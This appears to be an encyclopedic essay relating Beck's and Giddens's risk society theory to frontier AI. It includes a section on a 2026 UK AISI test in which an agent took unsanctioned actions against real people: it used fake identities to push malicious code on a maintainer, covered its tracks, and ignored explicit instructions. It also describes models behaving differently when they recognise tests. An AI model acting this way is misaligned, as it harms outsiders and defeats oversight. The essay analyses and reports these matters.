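# Risk society and frontier AI: manufactured uncertainty, organized irresponsibility and subpolitics

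## What did Beck and Giddens mean by a risk society?

A risk society spends more and more of its effort debating, preventing and managing risks that it has itself produced. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) coined the term in a 1986 book, published in English as *Risk Society* in 1992. The German edition sold some 60,000 copies in five years, which is very rare for a social science book that isn't a textbook, and it played a leading part in German debates about the environment. In Britain, the sociologist Anthony Giddens, director of the London School of Economics from 1997 to 2003, reached similar conclusions largely independently, though by the early 1990s he and Beck had read each other's work.

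Beck and Giddens wrote mostly about nuclear power, chemicals, food and finance. Their ideas might also apply to a later technology, frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models are trained on enormous quantities of data and can write, program, answer research questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A handful of companies, known in the field as frontier developers, build them. Most are American, and the best known are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts the dangers into five groups: misuse and crime, damage to the information people rely on, risks to critical systems, effects on social thinking and structure, and catastrophes that could threaten humanity's existence.

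### Chernobyl, BSE and CFCs

Beck conceived the book a few years before the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, according to *Revisiting Risk Society* (2011). He published it that same year, so its first readers met the theory while the fallout was in the news. Scott Lash and Brian Wynne, the sociologists who introduced the English edition, describe how the fallout affected sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. Rain brought radioactive caesium down on the hills, where it stayed far longer than scientists had predicted. Many farmers began to suspect that it came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site and that this was being covered up. The scientists insisted that they could tell the two sources apart, but the farmers had to take this on trust. Quite a few farmers also had children or friends working at Sellafield, which made them reluctant to voice their suspicion.

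Beck stresses that nobody could see or smell the caesium. In the early nineteenth century, sailors who fell into the Thames reportedly choked to death on its fumes rather than drowning, and anyone could tell that the river was foul without a laboratory. Radioactivity and pesticide residues, however, can be detected only through instruments and theories, so people depend on experts to tell them that they are at risk.

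In *Living in the world risk society*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, Beck (2006) recalls that a distinguished colleague at a British conference asked whether the risk society thesis had a "German taste", a taste of security and wealth. A couple of months later, the crisis over BSE, or "mad cow disease", broke out in Britain. This fatal brain disease had spread through British herds because farmers used cattle feed made from the remains of other animals. Ministers had their children eat hamburgers to prove that beef was safe. Beck remarks that this only made every later doubt count as a broken promise.

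In *Risk and Responsibility*, the text of a May 1998 lecture, Giddens (1999) used the same crisis to describe a dilemma for governments. If officials publicize a risk that turns out to be small, the public accuses them of scaremongering, but if they play down one that turns out to be serious, they are accused of a cover-up. Worse, a warning that works looks like scaremongering afterwards, because the harm it prevented never appears. Giddens's example is a campaign about unsafe sex after which AIDS spreads less than predicted. In 1998 he still thought BSE might leave humans unharmed. People did catch a fatal brain disease from infected beef, though far fewer died than the worst forecasts had suggested.

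CFCs make the cleanest case. They are gases that chemists introduced around 1930 as a coolant for refrigerators, and they did that job well. In 1974, about forty-five years after their discovery, the chemists Rowland and Molina proposed that they destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Beck takes this as the model of what he calls not-knowing: ignorance that bears on a decision, including ignorance of what one is ignorant of. Nobody weighed the ozone layer against the convenience of a refrigerator, because nobody suspected that there was anything to weigh. (Beck files the case under climate change, which muddles it a little. Ozone loss and global warming are separate problems, though CFCs contribute to both.)

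### Risk as anticipated catastrophe

In the 2006 lecture Beck distinguishes risk from catastrophe, defining risk as the anticipation of a catastrophe that has not yet happened. Once a bomb goes off, the risk of that attack is over, and people begin to fear what may follow, such as further attacks, war or the loss of civil liberties. A risk society therefore need not be especially dangerous. Beck considers the objection that Europeans are safer than most people elsewhere and that their worries are luxuries stirred up by the media. He answers that anticipating catastrophe compels people to act, regardless of the accident statistics.

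Giddens reaches the same conclusion through history. Life in the Middle Ages was full of hazards, but people took them as given, sent by God or simply part of the world. Giddens traces the word "risk" to Western explorers sailing into unknown waters. The idea came in with the ambition to control the future, so on this view a society that talks a lot about risk is one that expects to control its future.

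Beck had put it differently in *Risk Society*. The book defines risk as a systematic way of dealing with the hazards that modernization brings about, but it also claims that the hazards themselves have grown to an extent previously unknown, up to the possible self-destruction of all life on earth. The first claim is about what occupies people and the second is about physical danger, and Beck shifts between them. In a 1994 review quoted in *Generative AI as a tool and as a social actor* (Saponaro, 2026), the sociologist William Leiss complained that the reader is never quite sure whether it is risk or society that has changed. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to AI. It is easy to show that governments and the public are preoccupied with AI risk, but that preoccupation is not evidence that the danger is as large as they fear.

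### External risk and manufactured risk

Giddens's main contribution is to distinguish two kinds of risk. External risk is the risk of events that hit a person unexpectedly, as if from outside, but that happen regularly and often enough across a population to be predicted and insured against. A life insurer doesn't know which customers will die next year, but it can make a good estimate of how many will from a table of past deaths. Private insurance developed on this basis, and so did the welfare state, which treated sickness, disablement and unemployment as accidents of fate and pooled their costs.

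Manufactured risk comes from human development, especially from science and technology. There is little history to go on, so people often do not know what the risks are, let alone how probable they are, and experts may dispute whether a given risk exists at all. Giddens also uses the term "manufactured uncertainty" to mean much the same thing. He thinks more research will not necessarily resolve this uncertainty, because science and technology create as many uncertainties as they dispel. For example, research on red wine first pointed to harm and then to benefit, and drinkers had to decide what to do in the meantime.

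Giddens told the website *Edge* that for centuries people worried about what nature could do to them, through floods, famines and bad harvests. At some point in the last fifty years or so, he said, they began to worry more about what they had done to nature. He calls this the end of nature, meaning that hardly any part of the physical world remains free of human intervention. This also blurs the line between the two kinds of risk. A storm is the textbook external risk, but a warming climate may have made it worse.

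In manufactured uncertainty, as Giddens means it, nobody has the answer, and honest people with a large research budget may still fail to find it. Readers easily confuse this with manufactured doubt, which an industry spreads on purpose. Tobacco companies, for example, knew roughly what the evidence on lung cancer showed when they paid for campaigns to make it look unsettled. One of Giddens's own examples blurs the two. He says doctors encouraged smoking until some thirty years before his lecture, when "no one knew" what it would do. But by the late 1960s medical researchers had been publishing evidence against cigarettes for well over a decade, and the companies were disputing it. Smoking began as a case of manufactured uncertainty and became a case of manufactured doubt, and the same could happen with any product whose makers hold the best data on it.

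### Side effects and reflexive modernization

On Beck's account, an industrial society becomes a risk society mostly through side effects. A side effect, in his sense, is a harmful consequence that nobody aimed at, produced by an activity that is working as intended. For example, CFCs could reach the stratosphere without any refrigerator breaking. Side effects therefore differ from ordinary accidents and crimes, and the usual remedies work badly against them because there is no fault to repair and no culprit with a motive.

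Beck argues that people accepted pollution while hunger and want were pressing, because they saw it as a necessary side effect of escaping them. Once the welfare states of the West had eased that pressure, the justification weakened, and at the same time the hazards grew. He thought West Germany had been entering this transition since the early 1970s at the latest, as conflicts over who bears the risks joined the continuing conflicts over who gets the wealth. In 1986 he described Germans as living in a period when the two kinds of conflict overlapped, not yet in a risk society.

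Beck calls the whole process reflexive modernization. It is the hardest of his terms because "reflexive" suggests deliberate reflection, which is only part of the process. Modern institutions first face the consequences of their own activity, whether or not anyone is thinking about them, as when a farmer's pesticides end up in the drinking water. People may then notice and begin to question the institutions responsible. In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* (2009), Beck calls the first stage an unreflected self-confrontation and reserves reflexive modernization "in the narrower sense" for the second.

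Beck insists in every version of his argument that the trouble comes from success. Chemistry, nuclear engineering and industrial farming did what their founders hoped, on an enormous scale, and the scale produced the hazards. He therefore wants people to apply modern habits of doubt and argument to science and industry, which had mostly escaped them, rather than go back to an earlier way of life. He also rejects the idea that modernity is over. Beck describes the effect on public trust as a move "from trustee to suspect", in which people who once saw science, business and government as protection against risk start to see them as a source of it.

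### Three features of global risk

By 2006 Beck was writing about a *world* risk society, and he named three features that made its risks new. Strictly speaking, he attributes these features to how people perceive global risks, though he usually writes as if the risks themselves had them.

De-localization means that causes and consequences do not stay in one place. Beck applies this to space, time and society. In space, climate change crosses borders. In time, nuclear waste stays dangerous for so long that no one can set a limit on its effects. In society, the chains of cause and effect in a financial crisis are so long and complex that nobody can reliably say who caused what. De-localized risks still harm some people more than others. Oğuz Özgür, in *Rethinking Risk Society from the Global South* (2026), objects that Beck's universal language does not sufficiently explain how risks come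 to fall so unevenly between former colonies and former colonial powers. Beck partly concedes the point in the lecture when he says that catastrophic risk follows the poor.

Incalculability means that nobody can work out the consequences in advance. Beck draws on the economist John Maynard Keynes. In 1937 Keynes distinguished probable events from matters for which there is no scientific basis for any probability, such as the price of copper twenty years ahead. The CFC case is more extreme, because in 1930 nobody could have said what quantity to estimate.

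Non-compensability is the claim that money cannot make up for the damage. Industrial society could accept accidents as long as it could pay for them. If the climate has changed irreversibly, or terrorists already have nuclear weapons, it is too late for compensation. Beck, following the French thinker François Ewald, concludes that precaution then replaces compensation, and governments start trying to prevent dangers whose existence no one has proved. Trial and error also stops working, since a single error may do irreparable damage. As a rough practical test of whether a society has crossed this line, Beck proposed asking whether private insurers will still cover the danger.

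The three features need not occur together, and Beck does not say clearly what follows when they don't. BSE had a long incubation period and caused fear well beyond Britain, and in 1998 nobody could calculate its toll. But Giddens put its cost to the British economy at about £6 billion, perhaps more, which a state can pay, even though money cannot make up for the deaths. Since a danger may show one feature strongly and another weakly, anyone applying the list to AI has to assess each feature separately.

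### Accountability, definition and subpolitics

Three more of Beck's terms concern power. The first, *organized irresponsibility*, is a situation in which people and organizations create a danger but the prevailing rules hold none of them accountable. Beck stresses that nobody has to behave badly for this to happen, because science, business and politics produce the danger jointly, and each bears some of the responsibility but can treat the decisive part as someone else's.

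*Relations of definition* are the rules and powers that determine what counts as a risk, what counts as proof of it, and who must supply that proof. Beck modelled the phrase on Marx's relations of production because he thought the power to define risks would divide a risk society much as ownership of factories had divided an industrial one.

*Subpolitics* is the shaping of society from outside formal politics (elected bodies, governments, regulators and courts). In *Risk Society* it refers mainly to decisions in business, science and technology, which change how everyone lives without being put to a vote, but the term also covers movements, professions and consumers who resist those decisions.

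### Where Beck and Giddens differ

Giddens had spent fifteen years on general social theory, while Beck had studied institutions. Their diagnoses are still close enough that Giddens adopts several of Beck's terms, including organized irresponsibility. They disagree about how much good there is in risk and who should deal with the harm.

For Giddens, risk is also an energizing principle. Explorers, entrepreneurs and mountaineers are admired for seeking it, and financial markets depend on it. He notes that two of the most influential books on risk of the 1990s, Beck's and Peter Bernstein's *Against the Gods*, don't mention each other. Writers on environmental danger and writers on finance were hardly reading the same literature. A risk society also widens choice. Some women who could not otherwise have had children can now do so through reproductive technology, if they can pay. So Giddens is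 lukewarm about the precautionary principle, the rule that action against a danger should not wait for scientific certainty. He says it will often be right to be bold, since no one can reliably weigh an innovation's benefits against its dangers beforehand. This argument is weaker than he makes it sound. If the balance is unknowable, the argument supports caution about as well as it supports boldness, and the choice must depend on whether a mistake could be undone.

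Beck grants that risk can bring opportunity as well as danger, but he keeps asking whose risk it is. He describes every risk as a relation between at least two people, one who takes a decision and another who has to live with the consequences but had little say. A plant that gives an investor more choices, for example, may endanger the people who live next door. In the 2006 lecture, Beck says that defining risk is a power game in which the strong can enlarge the risks of others and reduce their own.

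Giddens says that technological change shapes people's lives more than almost anything else yet lies completely outside the democratic system, and Beck would agree. Giddens wants to bring it into that system. He thinks social movements and interest groups cannot reconcile conflicting interests and balance one risk against another, as parliaments do. A movement against a power station, for example, does not have to say where the electricity will come from. Beck puts more hope in movements. He sees protest as part of modernization rather than opposed to it, and he argues in the 2006 lecture that global risks give movements and states new legitimacy while weakening global business, whose investments help to cause the risks. He also wants governments to ally themselves with civil society, and thinks they have too often allied themselves with capital instead.

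### What Beck and Giddens said about AI

In his 1998 lecture, Giddens discussed Nick Leeson, the trader whose losses in Singapore brought down Barings Bank. The writer Simon Sebag Montefiore had described traders like Leeson as working on the last frontier of modern technology, with systems they did not understand. Giddens thought this was true of everybody. In a risk society, he said, people increasingly live on a technological frontier "which absolutely no one completely understands" and which opens onto many possible futures. The lecture does not discuss AI, and the shared word "frontier" is a coincidence, but the description suits current frontier AI models rather well. Developers train these models instead of writing their behaviour line by line, and can only partly explain why a model does what it does.

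Beck mentioned AI briefly in his 2006 lecture. He warns there that genetic technology, nanotechnology and robotics are opening a Pandora's box. Genetic modification, communications technology and artificial intelligence are now being combined, he says, in ways that undermine the state's monopoly on the use of force and will allow an "individualization of war" unless someone soon takes effective global measures. The remark is slightly odd for him, because he fears that individuals or small groups will deliberately use the technology as a weapon. That puts AI closer to terrorism, which he treats as intentional catastrophe, than to CFCs or the climate. He doesn't discuss AI companies there, or systems that do harm while working as their makers intended, although the rest of his theory seems most useful for those cases.

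The literature that applies the theory to AI is small, and most of it points out resemblances. In *Risk Society and AI* (2025), a short position paper, Følstad and Brandtzaeg argue that AI risks resemble Beck's in three ways: they are global and pervasive, they are diffuse and hard to predict, and they lack clearly marked culprits and victims. They conclude that people should assess the trustworthiness of AI for society as a whole as well as system by system, and that researchers should study the risks in the open. They also write that Beck did not address AI, which the 2006 lecture contradicts, and their third resemblance is shaky for frontier AI, since they themselves name OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic as well-defined providers. Baş (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Human and Society*, discusses technological hegemony, reflexive modernization, unpredictability and manufactured uncertainty,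 and worries mainly that people will let their own abilities wither and come under the direction of machines. The paper is descriptive and does not test whether this is happening. In *AI and cybersecurity*, Vulpe, Rughiniș and colleagues found themes from Beck, such as global reach and changing public trust, in the magazine *WIRED*'s articles on AI and security. Jong and Saponaro want to revise Beck. Jong (2026), in *When vulnerability becomes an asset*, points out that finding a weak spot in a dike makes people safer, whereas knowledge of a software flaw can be copied, sold and used for attack, so the search for weaknesses itself becomes a source of risk. Saponaro goes further and argues that Beck's idea of risk is too centred on humans, because a generative model's output never quite matches what its user intended and so humans no longer produce the risk alone. But side effects in Beck's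 theory already escape the intentions of the people who cause them, and a company still decided to release the model.

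## Is AI danger an unintended side effect or a gamble its builders chose?

Several of the people who build frontier AI warned of catastrophe years before they had a system that could cause one, and then kept building. The chemists who introduced CFCs, by contrast, had no warning about the ozone layer. Beck's first thesis, that modern societies produce their own dangers, holds for both technologies, but his model case, a side effect that comes to light decades later, fits AI much less well.

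### The warnings came first

In February 2015 the investor Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That December he helped to found OpenAI, which he went on to lead. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. Elon Musk, who had just registered his own AI company, was among them. No leading laboratory paused. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed it, and all three companies continued to develop AI.

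Anthropic has since been the most open about taking this gamble. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, the company writes that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and that it builds AI anyway, as a "calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders.

*Risk and responsibility at the frontier of AI* (Bojić, 2025) analyzes two long public interviews, one recent and one older, with each of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the method behind current models. It sorts their statements under 48 codes and seven themes. Hinton discussed superintelligence and other long-term dangers in 28 passages, sometimes giving a probability of extinction. Bengio raised the extinction or replacement of humanity ten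 times and compared present research to "playing apprentice sorcerer". His timeline shortened from 5–20 years in 2024 to 2–10 years in 2025. LeCun discussed long-term dangers in five passages and did not accept a risk of extinction in any of them. He argued that a machine would be dangerous in this way only if it had a built-in drive to dominate, which engineers can simply leave out.

Hinton and Bengio also spoke of anxiety and a duty to warn, and LeCun did not. Bojić reports regret as well, though some of Hinton's was about time he had not spent with his family. Six interviews coded by one person can't show what the whole field thinks. The choice of people matters more here, because neither of the two who warned was running a company. Hinton had left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely, and Bengio is an academic. LeCun, the optimist, was still at Meta, a large developer, when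 he gave his interviews. Most people who both warn about AI and build it are company heads, whom Bojić did not study.

### Side effects, attacks and gambles

In his 2006 lecture, Beck divides global dangers into two classes. Ecological and financial dangers are side effects, while terrorism is an intentional catastrophe, in which people exploit the vulnerability of an open society and the harm no longer comes from chance or accident. His example is the September 2001 hijackers, who turned passenger aircraft into missiles. Some AI dangers belong in the second class, such as a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's computers. But the danger doesn't fit comfortably in either class when a company thinks its product might one day cause a catastrophe, hopes it won't, and carries on.

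Beck's division treats two questions as one, whether anyone intended the harm and whether anyone foresaw it. In 1930, nobody intended or foresaw the harm CFCs would do, while the hijackers both intended and foresaw the harm they caused. The AI companies did not intend a catastrophe, but they foresaw the possibility of one, at least in outline.

Beck's idea of a side effect requires only that nobody aimed at the harm, so a gamble whose dangers were foreseen and accepted may not need a separate class. Several of his own examples were such gambles for part of their history. Manufacturers knew of the ozone hypothesis from 1974 and went on selling CFCs for more than a decade, until governments agreed in 1987 to cut production. Engineers who built nuclear power stations knew that a reactor core could melt. AI is unusual in its timing. By 1974 whole industries depended on CFCs, whereas in 2015 hardly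 anything depended on frontier AI, and stopping would have cost very little.

The third class is still useful because it changes what people should ask. When nobody foresees a harm, the obvious remedy is to look harder, but once somebody has foreseen it, the question is whether the people exposed to it agreed to the risk. This returns to Beck's point about who decides and who has to live with the result. The builders would not be the only ones to gain, as all three of Bojić's scientists expect large benefits in health, education and research. But most of the people who would be harmed if Anthropic's bet failed had no part in the decision to make it.

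Whether someone is gambling also depends on what they believe. If LeCun's laboratory had caused a catastrophe, it would have been a side effect in the older sense, because he did not expect one. Some critics suspect that the executives never believed their own warnings, which make a product sound powerful and may invite rules that only large firms can afford to follow. The executives' financial stake makes this suspicion reasonable, but commercial motives don't explain Hinton's and Bengio's warnings very well, and Altman wrote his 2015 post before he had an AI product to advertise.

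### The race between developers

Anthropic defends its bet by arguing that if it stopped, somebody less careful would carry on, which is also the usual reply to the charge of gambling. Suppose there are two companies. Each would most like to build while the other stops. Its second choice is that both stop, its third that both build, and its last that it stops alone. Each does better by building whatever the other does, so both build, although both would have preferred a joint halt. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it produces a race that neither company chose, even though each chose to build.

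On this account, the race itself is a side effect in Beck's sense, an unplanned result of firms competing as they are supposed to. For example, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google rushed out its own chatbot within months. In their interviews, Hinton and Bengio blamed the profit motive and asked for strong global rules, the remedy for a prisoner's dilemma. LeCun was more worried that regulation would stifle open research.

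The argument is a weaker excuse for the companies than it seems, because it depends on each preferring to lead alone rather than have everyone stop. A company that thought a race might kill everybody should want a joint halt most of all, and so be willing to stop once it was sure the others had. It lacks a way to check on its rivals, but it can help to change that, for example by accepting inspection or lobbying for a rule that binds everyone.

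The small number of companies matters too. One farmer who gives up a pesticide makes almost no difference to the river, but a single frontier developer that stops or starts changes the race for all the others. When former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, the field gained a developer that worried about safety, but OpenAI also gained another rival to keep up with. So it is fair to say that a company chooses to enter the race and chooses what to do about the rules, but less fair to say that it chooses how fast it has to move once it is in.

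### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Beck also makes the stronger claim that the institutions meant to protect people, including science, government and the armed forces, now help cause the dangers they should be dealing with. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, encountered something similar in July 2026.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 covers 122 runs with seven models, carried out to compare two simulated computer networks. In each network, an AI agent, meaning a model that works through a long task by itself, had to find a protected piece of data. The testers deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to find out what a capable attacker could do. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.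 Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm, though it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic regarded the behaviour as severe.

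The institute accepts part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Its staff had no dedicated system for monitoring the test as it ran, and the behaviour continued from 25 to 28 July before a general security alarm detected it. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

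This comes close to a side effect as Beck understands it. The internet connection made the test realistic, as intended, but it also let the agents reach real people. Some earlier incidents were more like ordinary accidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three occasions when Claude models got into real computer systems after someone misconfigured an outside company's test environment.

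Beck's claim is still too strong for the July case. The institute stopped the runs within about an hour of noticing the problem, published an account of what had happened and paused its riskiest tests. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and was ready to resume most of its work. Trial and error worked here, although Beck thinks it breaks down in many areas of global risk. The test also exposed a tendency, in a model Anthropic had deployed in June, that might otherwise have appeared where nobody was watching.

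Better procedures will still leave a trade-off between how safe a test is and how much it reveals. Anthropic first responded by calling for a broader conversation about how to test such agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The safest way is to simulate everything. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), conducted for the institute, did this with 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models ranged from 0% to 8%. But in 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. Nobody can be sure that it would act the same way on the real internet, so a simulated test may reveal less than a live one.

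UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The extent of such behaviour had surprised the institute in July, but by the end of September it had measured the rate in the new model. The harm from AI agents thus went from unforeseen to foreseen in about two months, compared with about forty-five years for CFCs. OpenAI knowingly accepted the risk, though it is smaller than 32% suggests because the public version has the filters that the testers had switched off.

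### The PHP flaws

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026, companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline in response to news that PHP had two critical flaws. In *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, Greig (2026) describes the events that led to the shutdowns, drawing largely on a statement by the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language.

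An outside audit had found one of the flaws in 2024. PHP's engineers could not agree on a fix, because each option threatened to break something else and nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. In 2026 outside researchers examined PHP with AI tools. On 11 August one of them, at the security company Calif, reported both flaws. OpenAI and two more security companies, Wiz and Trail of Bits, also found them. These reports made the full danger clear, and the foundation began preparing a fix confidentially.

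The secrecy lasted until two days before the release. Rumours spread on social media, and Calif mistakenly published a video of a working attack. The foundation also accuses another security company, Chainguard, of shipping the fix early, which let attackers study it before most users had it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment. The foundation brought its own release forward by a day, to 21 October.

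OpenAI presents the episode as a success, saying that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). But InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fix came out. Both can be true, since the auditors had a two-month start, but finding a flaw first is little comfort if attackers also find it before it is fixed. Greig reports that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, also saw attempted attacks. The foundation examined several attack programs that circulated online the evening before the release and found none that worked.

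Beck's claim about protective institutions fits this case, mostly because of the leaks. Calif and Chainguard are both in the business of protection, and by the foundation's account both reduced the time everyone else had to prepare. The audits are harder to blame, because the weakness already existed, PHP's own engineers had known about it since 2024, and an attacker with a similar model could have found it. Even so, some people probably ended up worse off, since the owners of systems that never get fixed were safer when hardly anyone knew about the weakness. Researchers at Cisco Talos estimate that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive the fix, and PHP no longer repairs its older versions.

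### A hazard that pursues goals

In Beck's scheme, only people such as investors, ministers and terrorists have purposes, while hazards such as refrigerants or the radioactive caesium on a Cumbrian hillside have none. An AI agent pursues a goal, at least in the sense that it tries another route when one fails, though it need not want anything in the way a person does. The institute describes the deception in July as a by-product of pursuing the task. It was therefore a side effect for the testers, but the agent used it as a means to an end during the run.

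To study how this worked, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulator. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers stopped it and asked, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. They then added an explicit instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Its reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. It sometimes took the year 2026, the actual date, as a sign that the whole environment was artificial.

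All the clearly invalid reasons supported continuing, a pattern the researchers call "motivated reasoning". They suspect, on what they describe as indirect evidence, that training favoured models which reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. Anthropic searched its own training for the source of similar reasoning in a separate incident and found no single cause. If the suspicion is right, Beck's theory still applies, but to the training. People still made the danger, because developers rewarded finished tasks and got, along with useful agents, a disposition they had not asked for and could not fully explain.

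*Systemic AI risks* (2025), a talk from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, places the break with Beck elsewhere, in the source of uncertainty. It says older theories traced uncertainty to the environment, as with the unpredictable spread of a disease, or to human ignorance. Its hypothesis is that with general-purpose AI, uncertainty seems to come from the systems' own capabilities, which are not tied to any one field and could turn an event into a system-wide disaster. This is only partly convincing, because not knowing what a model can do is still human ignorance, and electricity isn't tied to one field either. The July incident suggests that capability matters most when it serves a goal. In the 100 scenarios, when Mythos 5 held back from an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles, as did two of the other models. A more capable model would get past more of those obstacles.

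The danger from AI is also harder to measure than the danger from radioactive caesium, because a system with both goals and capabilities can behave differently when it is tested, while caesium decays at the same rate whether or not anyone measures it. Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5 in the simulated scenarios, and one of them, Opus 5.5, never tried to deliver an attack. But these models were also much more likely to recognize that they were being tested for alignment (whether they act as their developers intend), and Järviniemi and colleagues could not establish how much of the improvement was real.

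## Can the risk be calculated?

Beck thought that even a correct calculation of risk leaves out the politics, and that nobody can calculate the risk of the largest dangers. His first objection applies to AI with little change. Whether the second applies depends a good deal on the harm, and some AI harms are turning out to be countable.

### Probability times harm

Engineers usually define a risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. A 1% chance of losing £1 million, for example, is an expected loss of £10,000. They use this figure to compare very different dangers and decide which to deal with first.

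Beck objected in 1986 that risk "is not reducible to" this product, and he complained of the "mathematicized morality" of experts. He meant that the numbers depend on moral choices they don't show. Someone who sets a safe limit for a pesticide has to decide how many extra cancers are acceptable and whether a farm worker's exposure should count the same as a shopper's. The final figure looks like a measurement, and the people exposed may never learn that anyone made those choices for them.

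Beck's other complaint draws on Keynes and an earlier economist, Frank Knight. In 1921 Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. A champagne maker can add the usual loss from burst bottles to the price, but someone founding a new kind of business has no similar cases to count. Keynes's examples of uncertainty included the price of copper and how soon a new invention would become obsolete, and he wrote of such matters that "we simply do not know."

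Many statisticians reject the distinction. Following Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, they treat a probability as a degree of belief, which people reveal whenever they have to bet. A number can therefore always be given, but it describes the beliefs of the person who gives it. Others can learn about the danger from it only if that person's past estimates have come out right, and nobody has a track record of forecasting the end of humanity.

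Beck goes further than Keynes and says that when a catastrophe could threaten everyone, people can no longer rely on experience and science alone, but also have to draw on imagination, suspicion, fiction and fear. He admits that this blurs the line between reason and hysteria. His example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States and its allies launched at least partly to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, although nobody could know whether terrorists would get them. But Beck also points out that assuming there is no danger rests on the same ignorance, so being unable to calculate a danger is not an argument for waiting.

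### Estimates of catastrophe

Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers is still the usual point of reference for expert opinion on AI catastrophe. Of these researchers, 1,321 gave a probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Other respondents answered a narrower question about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, although a narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. The respondents evidently did not have settled probabilities in mind before they were asked.

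Earlier surveys have the same wording problem. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts when machines would match humans in most professions. The median respondent gave this an even chance by around 2040–2050. Respondents also put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three, but that is a much broader category than extinction.

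Forecasting tournaments recruit people with good records, but a good record on short-range political and economic questions may not carry over to AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI specialists and "superforecasters", who had done unusually well on such questions. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median specialist gave it 3%. The two groups argued for months but hardly changed their estimates. Both also thought it unlikely that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but AI systems did.

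The newer estimates come from more unusual samples. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of an event at Harvard University answered a version of the 2023 question. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The paper's explanations include self-selection, a change in the wording and two more years of AI progress. People who attend an event on AI and extinction are probably more worried than most, so the result is weak evidence of what experts think now.

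In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers to estimate the risk. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agreed far more closely than the human researchers did, but they shouldn't be counted as 241 independent experts, because they learned from much of the same text and probably share the same errors. When made to reason for longer, the models gave nearly the same estimates but were less certain of them.

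### A worked example

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects individual experts' published estimates of the risk. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.9%, Bengio at 20%, Hinton at 10–20% and LeCun at below 0.01%. If the loss is fixed at the lives of all 8 billion people now alive, these estimates give expected losses ranging from fewer than 800,000 lives to nearly 8 billion.

| Whose estimate | Probability | Expected deaths |
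| --- | --- | --- |
| LeCun (upper limit) | 0.01% | 800,000 |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | 0.38% | 30 million |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | 5% | 400 million |
| Bengio | 20% | 1.6 billion |
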